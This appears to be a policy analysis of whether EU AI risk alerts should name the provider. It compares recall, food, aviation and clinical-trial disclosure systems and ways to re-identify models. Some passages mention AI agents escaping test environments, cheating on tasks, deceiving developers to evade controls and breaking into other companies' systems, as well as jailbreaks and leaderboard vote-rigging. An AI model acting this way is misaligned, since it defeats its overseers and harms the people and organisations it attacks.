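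Naming the product did not end the deaths either. In a survey of three US states published a year after the recall, one in ten childcare facilities that looked after babies still used inclined sleepers. According to 93Q Country's *‘Babies continue to die’*, CPSC announced the recall again nearly four years after the first announcement because babies were still dying in the product. A named AI alert might likewise fail to reach a small business that does not know which model its software runs on.

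### The lettuce outbreak

In the sleeper case the product was still on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a different situation in late 2024, when romaine lettuce contaminated with *E. coli* made 89 people ill in 15 states. Thirty-six went to hospital and one died. Food Safety Magazine's *Uncovered* (2025) adds that seven developed a serious kidney complication.

The FDA knew which grower and distributor were involved in the lettuce outbreak but left both out of its public summaries, according to Food Safety News' *FDA remains mum on source of outbreak* (2025). The agency's reason was that the lettuce was no longer on the market. An internal report obtained by NBC News also explained that no contaminated lettuce was left by the time investigators had traced the source, according to NBC Miami.

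That answer is reasonable if a name only helps shoppers avoid the product, but it doesn't address accountability. Government reports linked the same grower to an outbreak in 2021, according to Food Safety News' *Federal agencies won’t report what companies were involved in romaine outbreak* (2025). Even after the bad lettuce was gone, a restaurant chain choosing a supplier would want to know that, and a family considering a lawsuit might too. In *WTF?*, Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning and who founded Food Safety News, criticised the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for closing the case without informing the public. He has a professional interest in learning growers' names, but his complaint holds regardless.

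The FDA's reason would rarely apply to an AI alert, because a model doesn't spoil and deployers may keep using it for years. Unless the provider has withdrawn or repaired the model, they need to know which one the alert is about. Even after a repair, a pattern of similar failures at one provider would matter to anyone choosing a supplier.

### Whether naming makes companies improve

The two cases suggest that publishing a name puts pressure on a company, but cases like these attract attention because something went badly wrong. Researchers have tried to measure the effect in two studies.

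The first concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the results with the companies' names in February 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

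All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

These numbers fit the idea that naming works, but they cannot prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. More importantly for alerts, the study compared companies that researchers had tested and named with companies they had not tested. It included no companies that researchers had tested but left unnamed, as an alert would do with a provider it kept anonymous.

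The researchers had sent the companies a draft without names in December 2017. IBM released its new version 66 days later, two weeks after the names first appeared in the press, so it had probably started work before then. Knowing that publicity was coming may have been enough to prompt that work. If so, the Commission could get some of the same effect by privately telling a provider that it will publish the name on a fixed date.

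This kind of pressure may lead companies to fix the problems that were publicized and leave similar ones alone. A later study, *Saving Face* (2020), found that Amazon and Microsoft both updated their products after public tests, and that both products then treated demographic groups most equally on gender classification, the task researchers had publicly tested. These products were much simpler than today's general-purpose models, which can fail in far more ways than one test can cover.

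The second study has a stronger design. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, adopted a policy of issuing a press release when its penalties against a site exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. *Regulation by Shaming*, a 2017 working paper by the economist Matthew Johnson, compares what happened around sites just above the cutoff and just below it. Such sites should be much alike apart from the publicity. Officials did not follow the policy strictly, but crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 25 to 30 percentage points, and Johnson's estimates account for this.

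Johnson found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other sites in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents also became less common there. Sites in other sectors did not change. For the named sites, the results suggested improvement, but the sample was too small to conclude much. His published article of the same title (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve what one press release did. The working paper's estimate was at least 40.

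Fear of similar publicity explains the improvement among neighbouring employers better than the possibility that they learned from the press release which rules to check. Johnson tested the second explanation in the working paper and found that employers did not correct the violations described in the press release more than other violations. The improvement also appeared only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), and workers there were better able to use bad news against an employer. Employers could have learned the same things about safety rules from an anonymous press release, but they would have had much less to fear.

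That suggests an AI alert without names would lose much of its power to deter, although Johnson did not test anonymous press releases. OSHA was also publicising violations that inspectors had already found and penalised. A panel that named providers on suspicion would frighten the industry too, but it would name some companies that had done nothing wrong.

### What naming costs

The harm to a wrongly suspected provider could be severe. In the deployer example, a named alert is wrong 40% of the time, yet every customer in that position leaves. They would leave even if the alert were only 11% likely to be right, because the expected loss from staying would still exceed the €100,000 cost of leaving. This is sensible for each customer, but none of them has to consider the provider's losses. A correction would not bring them all back, since returning might cost another €100,000. The panel needs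 only "reason to suspect" a danger, so it could do great damage with a weak alert.

Naming may also make companies less willing to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents in private, but a provider that expected to be named in an alert might keep quiet, or give outside testers less access to its models. The Commission can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for, and an early voluntary warning is often more useful than a carefully worded reply from a company's lawyers.

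The argument that naming companies makes them share less is stronger than the evidence for it. David Friedman, a former acting head of the US road safety agency, said the agency could call for the recall of millions of dangerous Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew. A regulator can evidently name companies and still do its job, though this does not show how much more the companies would have told it in confidence. In the sleeper case, Fisher-Price reported deaths to CPSC because federal law required it to. Legal duties to report may therefore limit the damage from naming, but they do not cover everything a provider might otherwise volunteer.

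Naming a model can also help attackers. If an alert reveals that a particular model will help people break into computer networks, criminals will know which one to use. Withholding the name is weak protection, however, because an attacker can try 12 chatbots in an afternoon, even though a deployer would need €100,000 to leave its provider. If the alert explains how to make the model misbehave, most attackers will find the model quickly, while honest customers still won't know whether they use it. It is usually safer to leave out the method, and to withhold the name for this reason only if the name would save an attacker a lot of work, as it might with an obscure model that has few users or a failure that takes weeks to reproduce.

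### Harm to innocent competitors

Leaving out the name protects the suspected provider partly by spreading suspicion over everyone else. Research on toy recalls gives some idea of how far suspicion can spread. In 2007 the CPSC announced a wave of recalls of toys and other children's products, mostly because of lead. Almost all the recalled toys were made in China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examined monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007.

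For manufacturers with recalls, Christmas 2007 sales in the recalled categories fell by about 30% relative to their other toys. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% less than at Christmas 2005. NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009) reports that between the first recalls in May and the end of the year, an index of toy companies with recalls lost 25.6% of its value, while companies without recalls lost 7.6%.

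Fashions in toys change quickly, so it is hard to know what sales would have been in a normal year. But sales of books and video games were not falling at the time, so a general drop in spending probably does not explain the whole loss. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) still found large losses at innocent manufacturers in the published version of the study.

The recalls did name the manufacturers, so the study shows that naming one company does not fully protect the rest. Parents had reason to suspect the innocent companies, since they often had their toys made in China too. AI providers also use similar training methods, so their customers may reasonably take one model's failure as a sign of trouble in others. An accurate warning about such a failure should cause competitors some loss, which is unfair only to providers whose models do not share the problem.

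An unnamed alert could harm more providers than a named one, or almost none, depending on how many providers it might refer to. In the deployer example with 12 providers, no deployer switches, so no innocent provider loses a customer. With five, each deployer's expected loss is €120,000. All the deployers leave if they can find a safe alternative, and on average 4.4 innocent providers lose their customers. If the alert had named one provider, the average would have been 0.4, which is the chance that the panel accused the wrong company.

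Innocent providers in a small group would also have a strong reason to announce that the alert was not about them, provided they knew that. Each believable denial would leave fewer candidates and put more pressure on those that stayed silent. If the details in an alert already narrow the field to four or five companies, removing the name may barely protect the suspected provider while considerably harming its competitors.

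## How existing alert systems decide what to withhold

A publisher can name the provider, hide every clue to its identity, or choose something in between. Some warning systems name the product but not the company, and others give the country of origin but not the brand. Others use code names or publish only yearly totals. The reasons for these choices apply only partly to AI.

### Safety Gate names the product

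Safety Gate is the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer goods other than food. According to Euronews (2026), national authorities report a dangerous product to the Commission, which checks the report and passes it to the other countries so they can search their own markets. The public can read selected details online.

Certifico reproduces an entry from early 2026 about a string of lights that could let water in and start a fire. The entry includes the brand, model number and Amazon product code, so an owner can check the lights at home and stop using them. But even this system does not identify everyone involved, since the entry gives only the type of business that acted on the danger.

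The EU's product safety regulation, as published by EUR-Lex (2026), entitles the public to know which product is dangerous, what the risk is and what measures are in place. If a company recalls a product, its written notice must include the product's name, brand and picture, and must avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary", which could make the danger seem smaller. The ban on such words suits a danger serious enough for a recall, but a notice about a suspected danger would mislead readers if it did not say that the danger was unconfirmed.

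Safety Gate also publishes later than the scientific panel would. It lists products that an authority or a company has already acted against, while the panel uses a qualified alert only to ask the AI Office to consider acting. The closest AI equivalent to a Safety Gate entry would be an announcement that the Commission had restricted a model or that its provider had withdrawn it.

Safety Gate carried a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). National authorities reported 5,794 follow-up measures, up 35% (Agence Europe, *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU*, 2026). These figures show that authorities use the system, but they are weak evidence about the value of publishing names, because authorities would receive the names even if the public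 did not.

Naming a product does not keep it off the market either. Many products that authorities had ordered off sale turned up on other platforms with no warning attached, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes results of its first product surveillance test*. The same could happen with AI models, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and offer it under a new name. An alert that names a model should therefore list the products known to use it and its known modified copies.

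### RASFF withholds the brand and the company

The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF), which dates from 1979, does a similar job for food. Authorities use it to exchange detailed files, including the information needed to trace a product. The public can search summaries in a database called RASFF Window.

The European Commission's *Standard operating procedures of the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed* (2016) list what a summary contains: the type of product, the hazard, any test results, the country of origin, the countries that received the product and the measures taken. The summary omits the brand and the company.

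An outside evaluation for the European Commission (2018), based largely on data from 2013, gave "Salmonella in sausages from Spain" as an example of what consumers see. Shoppers cannot tell which sausages to avoid, so they may stop buying sausages altogether. Similarly, a wholesaler who reads about a "food supplement from the UK" cannot tell whether it is in the warehouse. In a trade forum thread titled *RASFF Alerts*, a user called SerenityNow! asked how a company could know whether an alert affected it. Someone replied that the system lacked essential information such as brands, companies and lot codes.

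| | Safety Gate | RASFF |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Consumer goods other than food | Food, animal feed and materials that touch food |
| Brand | Published | Not in the central database, but sometimes in a linked national notice |
| Hazard, origin and measures | Published | Published |
| Public's legal entitlement | Product identification, risk and measures | Product identification, risk and measures |
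| Usual extent of a fault | A whole product line | Often a single batch |

### Why the EU made opposite choices

The Commission published brands under one of two similarly worded EU laws and withheld them under the other. Article 52 of the food law, reproduced in *Confidentiality rules for the rapid alert system* (2008), entitles the public to "information on product identification, the nature of the risk and the measure taken". *Directive 2001/95/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which governed consumer goods until December 2024, had almost the same provision. Both laws also had an exception for professional secrecy. Similar wording in a future rule on AI alerts would therefore not settle whether to name the model.

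The 2018 evaluation gave practical reasons for the difference. Contamination often affects one batch of food and leaves the rest of the brand safe, whereas a design fault in a charger is likely to make every unit dangerous. AI models are more like chargers, because every customer using the same version has the same underlying system. The batch argument applies to AI only when the fault lies in one version or in how one deployer set the model up.

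The evaluation also warned that companies might stop cooperating if RASFF named them. In 2013, 411 of the 3,130 notifications on the public database, about 13%, began with a company's own checks. That figure doesn't show how many reports would disappear if the system published names, and food companies are legally required to tell authorities about unsafe food they have sold. For AI, this argument for withholding names is strongest when a provider has volunteered the information, and much weaker when the panel found the problem through its own tests.

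One person interviewed for the evaluation thought the country of origin was more useful than the brand for spotting trends in imported food. In an AI alert, the country would be a poor substitute for the name. It could identify the provider if the country had only one or two developers of large models, and it would cast suspicion on all of the country's developers if there were many.

Early RASFF notifications about the 2011 *E. coli* outbreak linked it to Spanish cucumbers, but further tests did not support the link. Investigators eventually traced the outbreak to sprouted fenugreek seeds from Egypt. By then the warnings had cast suspicion on growers throughout Spain. Wrongly naming a single brand would have harmed fewer businesses.

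RASFF can also get names to the public through national authorities, a route an AI alert would lack. At the time of the evaluation, the consumer version of the database linked to national websites in 23 of the system's 32 member countries, and those sites could publish brands and photographs. Under the procedures, national authorities should identify a product if the risk is serious enough, especially when a company refuses to warn its customers or to cooperate. If the Commission copied only the central database, it would leave out the national websites, which give consumers the most practical help.

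In the evaluation's survey, 78% of the national contact points that responded thought RASFF balanced confidentiality and public information adequately, compared with 43% of other respondents. The contact points can read the full notifications, so they may not notice what the summaries leave out. The Commission should therefore test an AI alert on readers who have not seen the full version before publishing it.

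Some food businesses still oppose publishing company and brand names. In the European Commission's *All you need is… RASFF?* (2019), an association for food of non-animal origin objected that this would leave "too much room for interpretation". But in April 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it planned to identify recalled food by name and, if not, why it treated food differently from the goods in Safety Gate (*How the European Commission ensures the protection of consumers from food-related hazards*). Anyone citing RASFF as a precedent for unnamed AI alerts should mention that inquiry.

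### NASA keeps the aircraft type and removes the airline

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for the system but asked NASA to run it, because it expected people to distrust a program run by the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.

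Two expert analysts read each report within three to five days. According to NASA (2021), the staff combine reports of the same event and remove the names of people and airlines, along with flight details that might reveal them. The public database generally keeps each aircraft's make and model, because a warning about a confusing switch is of little use to pilots who don't know which aircraft has it.

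The FAA also gives people a reason to report. It generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver has other conditions, and it does not cover crimes or accidents.

If a report reveals a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert message to whoever can fix it, such as the manufacturer or an airport. Between January 2015 and June 2016, it sent 59 Alert Bulletins and 105 For Your Information notices, which cover less pressing matters (NASA, 2016).

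By 2017, ASRS had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alert messages (NASA, 2017), or roughly one for every 234 reports. The number of reports suggests that people in aviation trust the system, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the messages prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, report counts also can't establish how common a problem is.

### What would count as an aircraft type in AI

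A deployer uses a model that another company trained, much as an airline flies aircraft that another company built, so the closest equivalent of the aircraft type is the model. If the Commission copied ASRS exactly, it would name the model and conceal the bank or hospital where it failed, which is nearly the opposite of what the Future of Life Institute proposed.

That arrangement would still suit some alerts. A hospital might tell the panel that a model invented drug doses and that its staff failed to notice. If the alert named the hospital, others might not report similar mistakes, but every hospital that uses the model would benefit from knowing its name.

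To conceal the provider as well, the alert would need a broader category that covers several companies' models. Possible categories differ in how much they reveal:

- A description such as "coding agent with internet access" covers many providers and tells deployers which of their systems to check.
- "Open-weight model" leaves a smaller group, which may be very small when combined with a size or a country.
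- A range of training compute is safe if it is wide, but a narrow range at the top may fit only one or two companies.
- An unusual design or training method can identify the provider if only one company has said that it uses it.

A drafter can check whether a category conceals the provider by listing every model that fits it and counting the providers. Counting only the models can be misleading, because a description that fits six models from the same company still identifies that company.

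Readers often benefit more from knowing what the model was allowed to do than from knowing how it was built. A deployer who reads that "the agent could send payments without approval" can find and change that setting. Most deployers can't act on the fact that the model has over a trillion parameters, and that detail could help an outsider identify the model.

### Code names in AI testing

AI testers have tried replacing names with labels. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, published tests of five large language models and gave each a colour instead of its name. Because each model keeps the same label across tests, readers can compare its results without knowing who made it. They can see, for example, that the model that did best in chemistry was weak at hacking.

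The institute found that every model it tested for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was highly vulnerable. Deployers could act on that finding without knowing the models' names. Withholding names mattered more when results differed, because customers could not tell whether they were using one of the better models.

The institute has since published results that name the models. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart released joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The institute also publishes research on trends across many models, where readers have less need to know which company made each one.

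MLCommons, an industry group that develops performance tests, also withheld names at first and published them later. In April 2024 it released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark, with results for more than a dozen unnamed chat models. It called the release a proof of concept and warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe. Withholding the names made sense because the test might still produce unfair results. In December 2024 MLCommons released a more developed benchmark, AILuminate, and published named products' grades on a five-step scale from poor to excellent.

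The international network of AI safety institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) named the models in its early joint tests. Its first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and its second used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes mainly wanted to compare their testing methods. Anyone could download these models, so outsiders could run the same tests.

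In a qualified alert, a code name is useful mainly when the panel has compared several models. For example, if an alert reports that Model A left its test environment in 12 of 100 runs and Model B in none, readers can see that the failure is avoidable. The panel should assign new letters in each alert so that readers cannot combine clues about the same provider across alerts.

### Yearly totals in California and New York

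California plans to publish even less about individual cases. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law. In the EU, by contrast, a member of the public can request a qualified alert.

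The first yearly report has not appeared yet, so there is no evidence of how well this form works, but its limits are easier to predict. A legislator could learn from it that models had deceived their developers four times in a year and decide that the problem needed attention, but a deployer would need to know how the models did it and what would have stopped them. The report could also arrive too late to help, since an incident reviewed in February might not appear until the following January.

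Publishing only totals does not always hide which company reported an incident. Suppose a report counts three incidents of one kind, and only two developers have models capable of causing them. If one developer reported two of the incidents, it knows that its competitor reported the third. Journalists could make a similar deduction about an incident that had already become public. Statistical agencies often replace small numbers with a range, such as "fewer than five", to prevent this. Because so few companies build the largest models, doing the same here could remove much of the report's detail.

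The totals will also omit some events deployers would want to know about. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 might fall outside the definition, although the panel considered them serious enough for a special meeting.

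New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish an annual report. The shorter deadline should help officials respond, but early reports are more likely to contain mistakes. Deployers will benefit only if the office warns them before its annual report.

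### Deciding case by case

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, decides case by case whether to make its warnings public. It can address a warning to the EU, a member state or a financial supervisor. Removing the name would rarely work, because a warning about one country's housing market, for example, would be hard to disguise. In most cases the board must either publish the warning with the country's name or keep it secret.

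The board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish a warning. It must notify the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, early enough for the Council to react. It must also tell the recipients in advance, and they have the right to publish a reply. In November 2016 the board published warnings to eight countries about their housing markets. In September 2022 it published a general warning about the EU financial system that it had adopted a week earlier.

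Outsiders cannot judge how well the board makes this choice because they cannot see the warnings it keeps secret. Its published warnings also concern governments and markets rather than companies that could quickly lose customers. The scientific panel could still borrow much of the procedure. If it required two-thirds of the votes to publish an alert, it would need 40 votes when everyone voted, compared with the 31 it needs to send one.

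When the panel decides case by case, silence is the easiest choice. The panel could reduce that risk by setting a date for each decision and publishing the number of alerts it had kept secret. Once there were several alerts, the total would reveal little about any provider, but publishing it after the first alert might lead people to try to identify the company.

### Which form suits which alert

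These choices apply only where the law leaves the publisher free to make them.

| AI alert | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| The Commission has restricted the model, or the provider has withdrawn it | Name the model and version, as Safety Gate names products, and tell users what to do |
| Many providers' models share the weakness | Describe the weakness and the precautions without names |
| The panel suspects one model, and the suspicion is still secret | Give the hazard, the precautions and a broad technical category, but not the provider's country |
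| A deployer or an employee has reported a failure in confidence | Conceal the source, as ASRS does, and decide separately whether to name the model |
| The panel has compared several models with a new test | Use code letters that apply only to that alert |
| Almost any description would help attackers or reveal the provider | Include the alert in a yearly total |

The hardest case is a confidential suspicion about one model, because the deployers that use it need the name most. Product safety law suggests a partial solution, since it requires a company that recalls a product to directly notify every affected customer it can identify. AI providers usually have contact details for the businesses that pay for their models, so the Commission could ask the provider to warn those customers privately while the public alert leaves out the name.

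Private notices would not reach people who had downloaded an open-weight model or bought software built on another company's model. A provider with thousands of business customers could also expect one of them to leak the notice. Private notices would therefore work best for a model with few customers, or as a way to give deployers a few days to protect themselves before the name becomes public.

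## Finding the details that give the model away

Leaving the name out of an alert protects a provider only if readers can't identify it from the remaining details. Whoever prepares the public version therefore has to find every detail that points to a model and count how many providers fit each detail alone and the details in combination. Half of providers may have released a model this quarter, and a third may let anyone download their models, but perhaps only two have done both.

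### Listing the details and counting who remains

The drafter can work in this order:

1. Delete the direct identifiers. These include the names of the provider, the model and its products, the contact point that Article 90 requires, web addresses, and the version labels that software writes into test logs.
2. List the indirect identifiers, meaning every other detail that could narrow the field.
3. Write down every provider that a reader could suspect before learning any of those details.
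4. Add the details back one at a time. After each one, cross out the providers it rules out and count the rest.
5. If the count falls too low, remove or broaden a detail and count again.

| Indirect identifier | How a reader could match it |
|---|---|
| Release date | Providers' announcements |
| Open or closed weights | Looking for a download |
| Modality (text, images, sound or video) | Product pages |
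| Training compute | Providers' disclosures and outside estimates |
| Price | Price lists, including archived copies |
| Test scores | Public leaderboards and providers' own reports |
| Quoted output | Comparison with what the candidate models write |
| Facts of an incident | A news search |
| Provider's country | Any list of developers |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, has a useful test for what belongs on such a list. It publishes drug companies' reports on clinical trials, but the companies must first make the patients unrecognisable. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2016) ​counts a detail as an identifier only if it stays the same long enough to match, differs enough between candidates to tell them apart, and could be known to the person searching. "The model writes text" fails the second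 condition because it doesn't rule out any candidates. An undisclosed training budget may fail the third.

The guidance also asks companies to consider who might try to identify a patient, and why. For an AI alert, the people likely to identify the model are an investor who could profit from knowing its name, a journalist, a researcher who wants to show that the redaction failed, and an employee who recognises the incident. The employee needs so few details that no public version can be anonymous to everyone, so the count should consider only outsiders.

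### How many candidates are enough

Privacy researchers call a set of records k-anonymous if every record shares its indirect identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. If a trial report describes five women in their fifties from the same country, a reader who knows that a neighbour is one of them has a one in five chance of picking her record. In general, the chance is 1/*k*. For an alert, *k* is the size of the anonymity set, the group of providers that a reader cannot rule out.

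EMA advises companies to keep this risk at or below 0.09 for anything they release to the public, and to measure it for the patient who is easiest to identify. To meet that threshold, each patient must be in a group of at least 12, because a group of 11 gives a risk of 1/11, or about 0.091. EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) still encourage the same threshold.

The threshold is a convention that EMA took from a US expert report and earlier releases of health data, and a company can choose another if it justifies the choice. Companies did not always calculate the risk. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 medicines that were neither generics nor drugs for rare diseases. The assessment used words such as "low" for 26 of them and numbers for only two.

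The threshold also protects patients' privacy, and a company has no equivalent claim, which is a reason to accept a higher risk of identification for a provider. But journalists, investors and competitors would all try to identify the provider in an alert, whereas hardly anyone tries to identify a particular patient in a trial. The threshold is a reasonable starting point if the drafter records any decision to depart from it.

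If too few patients fit the details a drug company gives, the company can usually enlarge the group, for example by giving ages in decades rather than years. Broader wording can also make an alert fit more providers, but the number of existing providers limits how much this helps.

### Counting the providers

By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently published no count of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, or of their providers, but partial lists give a rough idea of the numbers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names six companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. That makes eight companies, though Soares gives the six only as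 examples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 leading models released since July 2024 by 13 developers. They did not choose the models by the Act's criteria, and some of the developers may not be active in the EU.

With eight providers, the risk is 0.125 before the alert gives any details, which is already above EMA's threshold. With 13, it is 0.077, which is below the threshold, but any detail that rules out two providers raises it to 0.091, which is above it. If the true number of providers is in this range, an alert about a model with systemic risk can include almost no indirect identifiers if it is to meet the threshold.

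If an alert describes a failure that only the most capable models could produce, the drafter should count only the companies that train such models, because readers will rule out the rest. Counting every company that trains a language model would make the risk of identification look smaller. The EMA form allows a similar choice. A company can measure the risk against the patients in one trial, in all similar trials or in a whole region, and the risk looks smaller with each larger group.

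### A worked example

Suppose 12 providers could be the subject of an alert. The draft says the model has open weights, which leaves four providers. It also says the provider released the model this quarter, which leaves two. The third column of the table assumes that readers suspect all the remaining providers equally. The last column assumes that they think one provider is five times as likely as each of the others, perhaps because of recent news about it, and shows the probability they give to that provider.

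| Details in the alert | Providers left | Risk if all are equally likely | Probability for the leading suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.083 | 0.31 |
| Open weights | 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Open weights, released this quarter | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

If all 12 providers are equally likely to be the one described, the alert passes EMA's threshold of 0.09 until it mentions the weights. If one provider is five times as likely as each of the other 11, the alert never passes, because that provider's probability is 5/16, or 0.31. Bringing it below 0.09 would take at least 52 providers.

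Counting the possible providers therefore gives only the lowest possible risk of identification. The real risk is usually higher, because readers already have opinions about which companies are careless and know which models have the most users. A drafter can allow for this by asking a few well-informed people who haven't seen the full alert to divide 100 points of suspicion among the providers. If anyone gives one company 30 points, a count of 12 possible providers offers little reassurance.

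The publication date can also give the model away, even if the text contains no dates. If an alert appears a week after a widely reported launch, readers will think of the new model.

### Scores that match a public table

A precise test score can identify a model on its own. Suppose a public leaderboard shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks. It lists one model from each of five providers, with cheating rates of 1.2%, 4.6%, 8.3%, 48.7% and 64.1%.

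If an alert reported that a model "cheated in 48.7% of runs", a reader could identify the model in a minute. Rounding the score to "about half" would not help, since no other rate on the leaderboard is close to 50%. "More than 40%" would narrow the candidates to two providers, for an identification risk of 0.5. Even "more than 4%", which would give a deployer very little information, would narrow them only to four, for a risk of 0.25.

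The panel's own results are harder to match to a model, especially if they come from a small number of runs. If a model left its test environment in 12 of 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. A reader who repeated the test on 12 models might find several in that range. But if only one model ever leaves its environment, the reader can identify it without a precise rate. The drafter should find out how other models do on the test before deciding that a score is safe to print.

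### Incidents that everyone has heard of

Some alerts would cover events readers already know about, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an agent running on two OpenAI models. Soares called it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

A drafter could replace "Hugging Face" with "a platform for AI developers" and delete the month and the fact that the agent used two models. That would leave "an AI agent broke into another company's systems". At the end of July, this description still matched only one publicly known case. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations, the description matched incidents at two providers, so the risk of identification was still 0.5. The drafter couldn't remove the break-in as well, because it is what the alert warns about.

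That incident was too well known for any redaction to disguise it. In such cases, the Commission can either name the provider, where the law allows it, or publish general precautions that don't mention the event.

An incident that is secret when the alert appears may become public later. If a newspaper reports it three months afterward, readers can match the facts to the alert. EMA tells companies to keep reassessing their published reports as new data and techniques appear. A drafter should assume that any unusual fact will eventually become public.

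### Quoted output

Quotations from the model are often the most convincing evidence in an alert, but keeping them risks revealing which model produced them. Software can learn to recognise a model's typical vocabulary, formatting and emphasis.

Much of the research on this concerns leaderboards such as LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Users there see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so a company that could recognise its own model could rig the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could query the models on the leaderboard directly, then train a classifier to decide whether a given answer came from the target model. Anyone who read a quotation in an alert could do the same with the models of 12 providers. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025),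 a classifier of this kind recognised 22 to 30 out of every 30 real answers from the platform, depending on the model and the questions. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) included answers from imitations of the target model in the training, so that their detector had to learn finer differences.

Sometimes a model can be identified just by asking it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 unreleased models from 10 providers on Chatbot Arena by asking them who they were, but could not identify another 14. A drafter should therefore check quoted conversations for passages where the model identifies itself.

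*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could still be recognised after another model had paraphrased, translated or summarised their answers. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) also tested recognition after removing formatting, punctuation and capital letters. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on subjects and model versions that were missing from the training data. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sent an application a few carefully chosen questions to find out which model it ran on, rather than relying on existing text. Desai and colleagues showed one text to a leading AI model and asked who had written it, without giving it a list of candidates.

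| Study | Task | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy achieved | Under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Name one of 42 model versions from answers to 8 questions | 2.4% | 95.3% | About 90% with 3 questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Name one of 5 chat models | 20% | 97.1% | 91.4% paraphrased, 91.8% translated, 58.1% summarised |
| Cho and Kim | Pick the target's answer from a pair, using 12 models in all | 50% | 89% to 100% | Not comparable |
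| Modarres and colleagues | Name one of 8 model families | 12.5% | 81% | 72% paraphrased, 56% if also stripped of formatting |
| Ko and colleagues | Name one of 5 model families | 20% | 99.7% | 74.3% with new subjects and new versions |
| Desai and colleagues | Name the developer without a list | Close to zero | 99.8% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (best detector) | 35.1% for eight other developers |

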